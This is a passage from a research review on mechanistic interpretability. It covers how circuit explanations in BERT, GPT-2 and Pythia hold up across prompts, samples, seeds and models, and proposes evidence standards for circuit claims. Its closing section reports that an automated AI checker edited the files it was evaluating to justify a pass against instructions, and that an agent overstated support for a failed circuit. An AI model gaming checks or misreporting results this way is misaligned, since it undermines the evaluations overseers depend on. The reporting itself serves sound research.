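Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, described an early case of explanations that held for only one collection of text. They picked neurons in BERT's last layer and read the ten sentences that activated each one most. In questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about what a song means. In Wikipedia, it responded most to sentences that began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, it responded most to descriptions of people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each pattern was clear enough that a researcher with only one of these collections would have had no reason to doubt it.

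Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences, so the patterns were real. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four text datasets.

BERT produces similar activations for similar sentences, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest in any direction within one collection are therefore likely to resemble one another. Their common theme may describe an edge of that collection rather than what the neuron represents in general.

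### The indirect-object circuit on altered prompts

A set of sentence templates can mislead in the same way. The three-step procedure for the indirect-object task gives no answer if both names occur twice, but GPT-2 small usually got such prompts right in Wang and colleagues' test. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They inserted one or two sentences such as "Mary was happy" and tested the model and the original circuit on 200 prompts of each type.

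| Mentions of the recipient | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

When the prompt mentions both names twice, the model's score still corresponds to odds of about 8 to 1 for the right name. The circuit does even better, but only because researchers test it by ablating every connection outside it. The circuit has a route from the second "John" to the Duplicate Token Heads but none from the second "Mary", so the ablation removes the evidence that "Mary" is also repeated. S-Inhibition Head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to the second "John" in the isolated circuit.

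Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that explained the full model on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections for each extra mention of the recipient. These circuits kept between 75% and 80% of the model's score. Starting the search from the old circuit made them more likely to find the same heads, but they also measured the effects of the other heads and found none worth adding.

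This can look like a success for the original explanation or a failure, because it bears on three separate claims.

- *The same parts recur.* They do, since all 26 heads matter again.
- *The same algorithm recurs.* It does in part. The heads still detect repeats, suppress a name and copy a name, but now something has to determine which repeated name they suppress. The order of the names seems to matter, because the model does better when the recipient comes first, and head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name came first.
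- *The explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs.* It correctly predicted that the model would do worse, but not that the model would still favour the right name by 8 to 1.

Nainani and colleagues emphasise the first of these and conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is a fair claim about the heads, but the three-step procedure needs revising.

### Several mechanisms under one task label

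Testing many tasks and prompts requires a faster way to find circuits than patching by hand. A common one is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. Ordinary patching needs a separate run of the network for every connection, whereas EAP-IG estimates all the effects together. If a connection carries activity $a$, its estimated effect is

$$(a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \times \text{average slope}$$

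where the slope is how quickly the score changes as $a$ changes. The method averages the slope over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs, because a single point can mislead. If the score is flat near the clean input and steep further away, the slope at the clean input alone would suggest no effect. The researcher averages the estimates over all the prompts and keeps the connections with the largest effects.

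Averaging over prompts can merge different mechanisms into one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by deliberately mixing addition prompts with prompts that state which object is in which box and ask what a particular box contains. The table gives scores for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than a fully ablated model. Each circuit contains 5% of the model's connections.

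| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts is as faithful as the separate ones, so a researcher could not tell from its scores that it combines two mechanisms, even though 15% of its connections appear only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the boxes circuit.

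The same thing could happen within what people call a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object sentences or replacing names with letters. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models, testing each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object listed scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

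A failure to transfer doesn't prove that the model uses a different algorithm, because the model might look up the eighth object in the same way as the first but through different connections. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure only if the drop was larger than chance variation in the test prompts would explain. That margin doesn't account for chance variation in the prompts used to find the circuit.

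They also tried to separate mechanisms automatically by grouping prompts for which similar connections mattered. The grouping separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, and in four of those pairs the groups' circuits clearly handled different parts of the task. Elsewhere the grouping was not consistently better than a random split, so for now it is mainly useful for suggesting where to look for separate mechanisms.

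### Circuits that change with the sample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much EAP-IG circuits depend on the choice of prompts. They randomly drew 100 new sets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and found a circuit for each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.56 across three tasks and three models. It was 0.79 with freshly generated prompts and 0.80 with rephrased ones.

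Drawing with repeats leaves out more than a third of the original prompts each time, so 0.79 is probably a better guide to what another team would find with its own prompts of the same kind. That is a fair amount of agreement, but about a fifth of the connections still appear in only one of the two circuits.

Some of the variation comes from the network itself. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With 100 independent prompts, the uncertainty in the average would then be only $0.5/\sqrt{100}$, or 5% of the mean. A simpler estimate that uses the slope at one point was much noisier, with a standard deviation often larger than the mean.

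Changing the settings had a larger effect than changing the prompts. For the task of choosing a later year, two versions of EAP-IG gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with only three in common:

$$\frac{3}{10 + 28 - 3} \approx 0.086$$

The overlap figure exaggerates the disagreement a little, since it could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36, even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one. On the indirect-object task, each circuit for this model gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. The instability of these circuits is a good reason not to trust them, but it doesn't show that circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour are equally unstable.

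One response is to keep only the parts that survive changes to the examples. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), Anani, Lorenz and colleagues delete each example with probability $p$, find a circuit from the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a part only if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the circuits. They proved that, with 99.9% confidence, the choice of parts would then stay the same after any $r$ additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

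$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The image experiments usually use $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$. The fraction is then about 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to only one example. Covering more changes requires deleting more examples each time, which works only with a larger set.

In GPT-2 small, this procedure removed 58% of the connections from the EAP-IG circuit for the indirect-object task without reducing its accuracy. On a harder version of the task with unfamiliar prompts, the certified circuit scored 91%, the ordinary one 85% and the full model 79%. A circuit that is more accurate than the model is not a faithful account of it, as the altered indirect-object prompts showed, though Anani and colleagues treat the higher accuracy as an improvement.

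On one set of difficult photographs, an image classifier was right 7% of the time and its certified circuits were right 94% of the time, but the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100%. Stability also doesn't rule out a consistent mistake. If every crocodile in the examples is in water, parts that detect water will stay in the circuit however many examples are deleted.

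### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

A part can also recur across examples because the network needs it for almost everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested for this with six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to find the most important 10% of the model's parts. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that were in this top 10% for at least half of the examples.

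They measured consistency as the share of one example's important parts that belonged to the task's circuit. They measured specificity by comparing the accuracy lost on a task after ablating its own circuit with the average loss after ablating the other tasks' circuits.

| Parts | Consistency (median) | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
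| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and layers were highly consistent, but ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as ablating the task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were heads, one of which was an attention sink. Addition was a partial exception. Ablating the parts that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

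The few neurons that recurred were much more specific, but they were only a small part of what mattered for any one example. Ablating them made no difference on the indirect-object task. A second circuit-finding method gave the same contrast between neurons and larger parts, but its circuits of heads and layers overlapped with EAP-IG's by only 0.23 when both methods were applied to the same task. EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task.

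Li and Subramani suggest that two tasks can use the same parts of a model without using the same algorithm. Earlier researchers had found that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 medium's indirect-object circuit were also used in a task about coloured objects, and took this as a sign that the two tasks use a similar procedure. They may still be right, because most of the overlap Li and Subramani found was in MLP layers rather than attention heads. But their conclusion would be more convincing if the 78% were compared with the overlap between unrelated tasks.

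Yavuz's groups of 12 neurons show why an effect on many questions can be less informative than an effect on only a few. Setting the group for capital cities to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 24% on ten new questions, almost as much as on the original ones, but the group's activity hardly varied from one question to another. The groups for two-step questions, such as the one about *The Lion King*, affected rephrasings of the same question but had little effect on other questions, as one would expect if they carried something specific to the question.

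### Other seeds, sizes and model families

An explanation that holds for new prompts may still apply to only one network. The most direct check is to retrain the same design from a different random start. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did this with 26 designs, training the smaller ones 50 times each and those the size of GPT-2 small five times. They matched each attention head with the head in the same layer of another copy that had the most similar attention pattern. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity in one eight-layer design was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Training with weight decay made heads more alike across copies.

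The middle layers were the least stable, and these include layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small's 12, where the S-Inhibition Heads are. A poor match doesn't show that the copies use different algorithms, since two heads in one copy might split a computation that a single head performs in another. Heads can also match well just because both attend to the first token, which is weak evidence of a shared algorithm.

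In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes several ways circuits can be the same across models: what a part does, where it is, when it develops, which other parts it works with, and what its weights look like. Trott tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in nine copies of Pythia at each of four sizes. These heads developed at nearly the same point in every copy, after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions in the model varied much more.

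Whether an explanation holds in other models also depends on the level of description. Earlier work on modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face) seemed to show that different networks learn different circuits for the same task. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that such networks arrange the numbers in the same geometric shapes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, finds good support for the claim that similar features and circuits recur across models, but less for the stronger claim that models converge on the same representations, partly because the usual similarity scores are fragile.

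An algorithm can also persist while the parts that carry it out change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed the indirect-object circuit through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, head 4.6 began moving names after about 4 billion tokens of text and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance held up. At each step, the Name Movers and the heads that suppress repeated names together accounted for more than 70% of the measured performance. An explanation that specified which heads were involved would have become false after 30 billion tokens, even though a description of the algorithm would still have been correct.

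This is good evidence that the general scheme holds beyond a single checkpoint. But the researchers worked out the algorithm as it stood at the end of training and then looked for the same types of head at earlier checkpoints, so they could have missed a different mechanism behind the performance those heads don't explain. They also point out that the Pythia models share an architecture and a training set-up, and that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

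Models that share so much are not independent evidence about language models in general, for the same reason that biologists count independent origins and not species. If the results for any two of $n$ models have a correlation of $\rho$, the models provide about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Trott's nine copies at four sizes make 36 models. With a correlation of 0.5, chosen only for illustration, they would be worth about two. The discount applies to claims about all language models. For the narrower question of whether this architecture and this text reliably produce a certain head, retrained copies are exactly the right sample. To find out which of the two is responsible, researchers would have to change one and keep the other fixed.

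Comparing GPT-2 with Pythia is more informative, because different organisations trained them on different text. Both have Name Movers, S-Inhibition Heads and Negative Name Movers. The Negative Name Movers work against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but Tigges and colleagues found that they help in Pythia, because they mostly lower the logit of the wrong name.

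## A proposed standard of evidence for circuit claims

Researchers have tested the indirect-object circuit in more ways than almost any other, and it has passed some tests and failed others. Whether that is a good record depends on what they claim about the circuit. Researchers have not agreed on what evidence each kind of claim needs, although several proposed rules in 2026.

### Proposals from 2026

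Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, borrow their rule from economics. An economist who claims that a course raised people's wages has to rule out the possibility that more ambitious people signed up for it. If the organisers allocated places by lottery, ambition can't explain the difference, and readers can check whether the lottery was fair. Economists call the conditions that a causal conclusion depends on its identification assumptions. Lin and Liu want papers on neural networks to list theirs. For activation patching, they name three:

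- The circuit includes every route by which the network produces the behaviour.
- Patching doesn't switch on routes that are normally inactive.
- The score measures the behaviour the researchers care about.

Under the proposed rule, researchers who make a causal claim would say so in the abstract, name the method behind it and list their assumptions. They would test each main assumption, show how the results change without it, or say what finding would count against it. They would also explain what remains of the conclusion if an assumption fails.

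Lin and Liu checked ten papers to show that the rule is needed. They chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them. None of the papers had a section listing its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as enough to support a causal claim, and three more did so in part.

A second audit, in which two coders reviewed 30 papers, also found no such section. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen a section in the body of a paper. They also agreed only 57% of the time on how far each paper disclosed its assumptions. Either 19 or 26 of the papers relied on a score in place of an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. The audits therefore show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

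Wang and colleagues tested their indirect-object circuit for completeness and reported the subsets of heads on which it failed. Lin and Liu are therefore too harsh in recording the paper as containing no test that could have counted against its claims. Under the disclosure rule, Wang and colleagues would also have had to say what that failure meant for the claim that the circuit explains the behaviour.

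Eftekharizadeh is more concerned with the experiment than with how researchers report it. Every positive result needs a control that goes through the same procedure with the identity of the variable removed, and only the excess counts as evidence:

$$\text{specificity} = \text{effect of the intervention} - \text{effect of its matched control}$$

For the direction that seemed to carry the expert's cue, the excess was only 24 to 39% of the effect. The right control depends on the inference. If a few components seem to carry an effect, the researcher compares them with components of the same type and layer and of similar general importance. If copying activity between runs changes the output, the researcher also copies activity from a run with a different cue.

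Eftekharizadeh fixed these rules before looking at the results and analysed each set of test questions only once. A failed control supports only the conclusion "not established", because the model may use the information by a route that nobody tested.

Hu and colleagues base their advice on the questions that different kinds of evidence can answer. They advise researchers to check, in turn, whether they are studying the right type of object, whether the network uses the information it contains, what each component does, how the components depend on one another, and what stays the same across conditions. The answer to each question depends on how the researchers took their measurements.

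Hu and colleagues illustrate dependence between components with a 2016 experiment on mice preparing to move. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a brain area that plans movement, that side's activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Each side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing one side at a time could not have shown this. Hu and colleagues expect researchers to revisit these questions as results come in, rather than work through them once as a checklist.

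Lan and colleagues propose changing how researchers review work after publication, through a platform where anyone could post a replication, a failed attempt or a criticism of a single graph. The platform would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and warn readers when one of those failed. Guidelines would develop from these discussions.

As a small demonstration, Lan and colleagues had a language model check a toy explanation of an indirect-object circuit against ten guidelines. The explanation met eight but failed two because it didn't mention other random starts or other ways of breaking a tie over which of two components to remove. The language model only read a written account, so the eight passes show that the account described the right kinds of evidence, not that the evidence was sound.

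McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set numerical pass marks in advance for an explanation of a tiny transformer that tracks nested brackets. The explanation had to match the network's output probabilities and weights, and the effects it predicted for patching and ablation had to correlate with the measured effects above 0.99.

Three of these four tests were uninformative when McCann applied them to the network that the explanation described. McCann had built the explanation from that network's own weights, so the weights matched automatically. The method for predicting the effects of interventions was also mathematically equivalent to measuring them. McCann had planned to use a different method, but its correlations with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five networks.

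McCann reports all this openly, including that the explanation narrowly failed the one real test, with a mismatch in output probabilities 1.74 times the limit. A threshold set in advance is a safeguard only if the explanation can fail to meet it. The thresholds were more useful on retrained copies of the network, where the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, too low to pass. That failure led McCann to find that the copies perform the same computation in rotated coordinates.

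### Matching evidence to the claim

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* comes closest to matching evidence to the strength of a claim. It lists six levels for claims about features. The lowest is that the network's activity carries some information about the feature, and the highest is that the account predicts the results of changes that weren't used to construct it. None of the levels covers why training produced the feature.

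The standard in the table below is a new proposal, which no journal or research group has adopted. It covers five things a researcher might mean by saying that head 9.9 moves the name.

| Claim | Main rival | Required control | Decisive test | Refuting result | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The information is present | The probe learned the answer itself | The same probe fitted to shuffled labels | Read the name from the head's output on unseen sentences | The probe does no better than with shuffled labels | "The name can be read from the head's output" |
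| The head affects the behaviour | The intervention disrupted the network in general | An edit of equal size with no information about the name | Remove the head's contribution and restore it, with likely backups ablated | The score changes no more than under the control | "The head affects the score on these prompts" |
| The head performs a particular operation | Another operation that gives the same results on the tested prompts | A change to the sentence that should not affect the head's output | An input on which the two operations give different outputs | The output matches the rival's prediction | "The head copies the name it attends to" |
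| The circuit is the whole mechanism | A different circuit, or a shortcut that works only under ablation | Random circuits that keep the strongest heads | Remove the same parts from circuit and network, choosing parts to make them disagree | They disagree by more than a margin fixed beforehand | "This circuit accounts for the behaviour under these ablations" |
| Training produced the head for this effect | The head is a by-product, or formed for another use | Training with an equal amount of unrelated text removed | Retrain without the text that made the effect useful | The head forms just as often | "Training favoured this head for copying names" |

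A claim has to pass its own tests and those of the claims above it. The claim about training only has to pass its own, because a head may have formed because of an effect that it no longer has.

Each row has a precedent in biology. Reading the name from the head's output corresponds to Falkow's condition of association, which requires that disease-causing strains carry the suspected gene. Removing and restoring the head's contribution follows his other two conditions. The test of an operation resembles using the physics of water to predict where a fish's eye should sit. The test of whether a circuit is sufficient is based on Orzack and Sober's comparison of a selection-only model with a fuller one, and their insistence on individual measurements is a reason to report results for each prompt. Retraining corresponds to the deer-mouse experiment, in which researchers changed the soil and observed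 whether selection favoured a different coat.

Four rules apply to every claim:

1. **Name a rival in which the component has no function.** For self-repair, the arithmetic of LayerNorm was such a rival. A researcher who asks only what a head is for will go on proposing purposes, as Lloyd warned.
2. **Decide beforehand what result would count as failure.** This means fixing the score, the prompts, the type of ablation and the margin. Researchers who change any of these after seeing results should report both versions.
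3. **Report how many explanations the researchers tried.** One success means much less after nine failures.
4. **Test on cases that nobody used to form the explanation.** New names in an old template are a weak version of this. New sentence structures are better.

Claims that use the permitted wordings must also state their scope. *FlyHack* (2026) tested explanations of a model of the fly's visual system whose connections follow a map of the real one. The circuits that met its criteria varied with how the researchers represented them and which trained copy of the model they examined. The paper therefore recommends that a claim state the model family, intervention, circuit representation and trained network for which it holds.

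### Applying the standard to the indirect-object circuit

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* counts the indirect-object circuit among the strongest evidence that circuit analysis is useful. Under the proposed standard, the evidence is strong for some claims about the circuit and missing for others.

| Claim about the circuit | Verdict | Most useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| The name is present in the Name Movers' output | Supported | None is urgent |
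| The main heads affect the choice of name | Supported | Edits of equal size with no information about the names |
| The heads carry out their stated operations | Supported for copying, contested for suppression | What decides which of two repeated names the heads suppress |
| The 26 heads are the whole mechanism | Contested, and the strict version fails | Add the MLPs and repeat the search for disagreements |
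| Training produced the heads for this task | Untested | Retrain GPT-2 small without sentences about giving |

Wang and colleagues' copying test used only the network's own weights, so the evidence that the name is present doesn't rely on a fitted probe.

Several kinds of intervention provide evidence that the main heads matter, and the same 26 heads mattered again on altered prompts. The evidence is weaker for the circuit's minor parts, since Shi and colleagues could remove about a fifth of the circuit's connections with little loss of faithfulness. Ablating the three Name Movers together did little harm because the Backup heads took over, so this result doesn't refute the claim. The table therefore also requires ablating likely backups.

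*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence about what the heads do. If two heads perform the same operation, exchanging their weights should change the model's predictions little. The researchers exchanged weights between every pair of 18 heads from the circuit and measured how far the predictions shifted. They then scored the published groups from −1 to 1, where a high score means that heads are more interchangeable with members of their own group than with other heads. The published groups scored 0.21, and random groups averaged −0.28.

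So the groups reflect a real similarity, although 0.21 is well short of a clean division. The test can't show whether a group is labeled correctly. Separate evidence supports the claim that the Name Movers copy, since each one's output follows the name it attends to. The account of the S-Inhibition Heads is incomplete, since head 8.6 attends about equally to both names when both occur twice.

Using a greedy search, Wang and colleagues found subsets of heads on which their circuit and the network disagreed badly. This is enough to reject the claim that the 26 heads are the whole mechanism. Lan and colleagues also recall a result that never appeared in a paper. A researcher retested the circuit with causal scrubbing, which replaces activity in a network with activity from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference,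 and the researcher was unsure how to interpret the figure. Researchers can still validly claim the circuit's 87%, but only for mean ablation of whole heads on the original templates.

The last claim is open because nobody appears to have run the necessary training experiment. Finding Name Movers in Pythia models suggests that training on ordinary text reliably produces such heads, but copying names also helps a model predict lists, dialogue and many other kinds of text.

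Within these limits, one could claim that in GPT-2 small, on short sentences of this type, some attention heads detect a repeated name, others direct attention away from its position, and others copy the remaining name. One should add that the MLPs also contribute in ways the account doesn't describe.

### Objections to stricter standards

Researchers need freedom to explore, and rules can discourage them from following up odd results. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, hopes the field will remain "creative, chaotic" and defends what it has achieved that way. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of explaining an image classifier to build a better one. The discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better state-space models, an alternative to transformers. Work on the internals of image models led to register tokens, extra tokens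 that improved those models.

This is a good defence of exploration, but it doesn't remove the need for tests. Induction heads inspired better designs even though researchers later revised the claim about their role in in-context learning, so an idea can be fruitful without accurately describing a network. The proposed standard restricts only how researchers word their conclusions. They can still try anything and report what they notice. Potts himself asks for deeper theoretical work to give the field solid foundations.

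Lan and colleagues consider the related objection that the field is too young for standards. They reply that early drafts will reveal where researchers disagree, and that general methods such as activation patching are likely to outlast particular tools. Their guidelines would be minimal and open to revision. The same approach seems right for the margins in the table, because researchers can set them sensibly only after seeing how much results normally vary.

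Others object that a tool can be useful without a full explanation. Neel Nanda, who worked on several of the studies discussed earlier, favours pragmatic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes as developing safety interventions and judging them on proxy tasks. Stephen Casper has argued for judging interpretability by engineering standards. Someone who wants to detect deception in a model may need only a probe that works reliably on new cases, not an explanation of the circuit behind the deception.

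Under the proposed standard, a claim that a probe works doesn't require evidence for a whole mechanism. But practical success can't be used as evidence for a mechanism. Hase and colleagues' edits to stored facts worked at almost every layer they tried, so a successful edit didn't show where the model stored the fact. Claims of usefulness also need testing. Lan and colleagues point out that a steering method may look effective on a benchmark that omits the cases that matter in practice.

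Potts concedes that, as of August 2025, he had no success story for interpretability in AI safety. His example is the version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit. The lack of a success story counts against claims that circuit research has already made models safer, but it doesn't affect whether a particular circuit explanation is true.

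Checklists can also give false assurance, as McCann's automatic passes show. Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate. Lan and colleagues imagine an audit of a medical model that sorts patients by urgency. The study's data, prompts and code all pass inspection, and repeating the experiment gives the same results, but the study has measured only the probability of the label "urgent".

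Suppose the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.4, "not urgent" 0.4 and "unclear" 0.2. A patch that eliminates "unclear" and keeps the other two equal raises "urgent" to 0.5. The component looks important, but the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "not urgent" stays at zero, so it has no effect on the choice between them. The study would still pass a checklist that only required it to report a score. This is a reason for studies to state what result would refute each claim and to publish their measurements, so that readers can judge the evidence as well as the completed checklist.

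The objection about cost is partly right. According to *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), the cost of establishing a claim about a circuit grows with the inverse square of its distance from the threshold. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a circuit keeps at least 80% of a network's performance. If "distance" here means percentage points, a circuit that really keeps 82% needs

$$\left(\frac{90 - 80}{82 - 80}\right)^2 = 25$$

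times as much evidence as one that keeps 90%. A researcher who can't afford that can make a weaker claim, such as that the circuit keeps at least 70%.

Some of the most useful controls take little work. Fitting a probe to shuffled labels takes about as long as fitting the original, and patching the whole state as well as a learned direction adds little more. Retraining takes a lot of compute, but Bali and colleagues trained five copies of each of their designs the size of GPT-2 small. Outsiders usually can't retrain the largest models, so they should present claims about why training produced a component in those models as conjectures.

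### Explanations produced and tested by AI

AI agents may reduce this effort, but they can also produce plausible explanations much faster than people can check them. Some systems automate only the search for a circuit. *MechRL* (2026), for example, trains agents to find a small set of connections that preserves a behaviour, and leaves people to interpret the components.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) automated the interpretation of circuit components. Their agent examines a component, proposes what it does, designs an intervention to test it, and tries again if the test fails. They evaluated the agent on 84 small transformers that researchers had trained to follow short, known programs. They ran it with four language models, and the best scores on each measure were 79% of components put in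 the right category and 83% of tasks identified.

The three commercial models were better at basing hypotheses on what they had observed than at designing sound tests. On a sample of 17 components, human judges gave them an average of 1.94 out of 2 for the first and between 1.24 and 1.71 for the second. The model that designed the best tests often couldn't carry them out, because only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded.

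Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to a general coding agent with no prescribed procedure. It intervened on the network in 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and inferred the task from examples without loading the network in the other four. Yet it identified the task as often as the agent that had to run tests, about 77% of the time. A reader who saw only the final answers would not have known that about half of the explanations were untested.

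Guessing probably worked so well because people had written the programs. In these networks, the true explanation is one that a person thought of, so plausible explanations are true more often than they would be in an ordinary language model. When Khan and colleagues tried an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, the results varied much more. With one model, the agent described eight of ten components correctly and two partly. With another, it got seven wrong, often because it mistook signals that merely accompanied the answer for its causes.

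Agents can also recall published answers. Haklay and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 explain circuits from six earlier studies, and its explanations often agreed with the published ones. But when they asked the model directly about the indirect-object circuit, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. To test how much it relied on memory, they mixed noise into the experimental results it received. Its accuracy fell substantially only when the mixture was more than 70% noise. The drop shows that it was using the results to some extent, but its accuracy under milder noise could have come from either memory or good inference.

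Published explanations may also be wrong, which makes agreement with them a poor measure. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in a small Pythia model a previous-token head. When the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

AI can help with checking as well. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that evaluates interpretability research by rerunning its code. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. The agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts found, and 51 more that the experts had missed. The experts took an average of 2.2 hours per project. The agent usually took less than half an hour on the AI agents' projects and about an hour on those by people. It agreed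 with the experts on more than 80% of judgements, but agreement fell to about 45% on average when it couldn't run the code.

In one of the projects, an AI agent tried to replicate the indirect-object circuit. The agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But the circuit's average logit difference was −4.2% of the full model's, so on its own the circuit gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit on average. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent may have relied on its memory of the original paper. In another project, ablating the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components.

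Automated checkers also need to be checked. In early trials, Bai and colleagues' agent sometimes edited the files it was evaluating so that it could justify a pass, against its instructions. The researchers then restricted its access to the files. The human experts also found 20 problems that the agent missed, including a report that presented the result from a single translation task as an average over all tasks.

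Language models have improved since these systems were built, so the error rates are probably out of date. But better models won't remove the problem of repeated attempts. Khan and colleagues' agent could try up to three hypotheses for each component. If only 10% of false hypotheses pass a test, there is still about a 27% chance that at least one of three independent false hypotheses will pass. An agent that explains thousands of components could therefore produce hundreds of false explanations that have each passed a test. However, an agent can automatically log every hypothesis and failed experiment, which human researchers rarely do. Publishing those logs would let readers count the attempts, and a separate agent could test the surviving explanations on prompts the first agent hadn't used.
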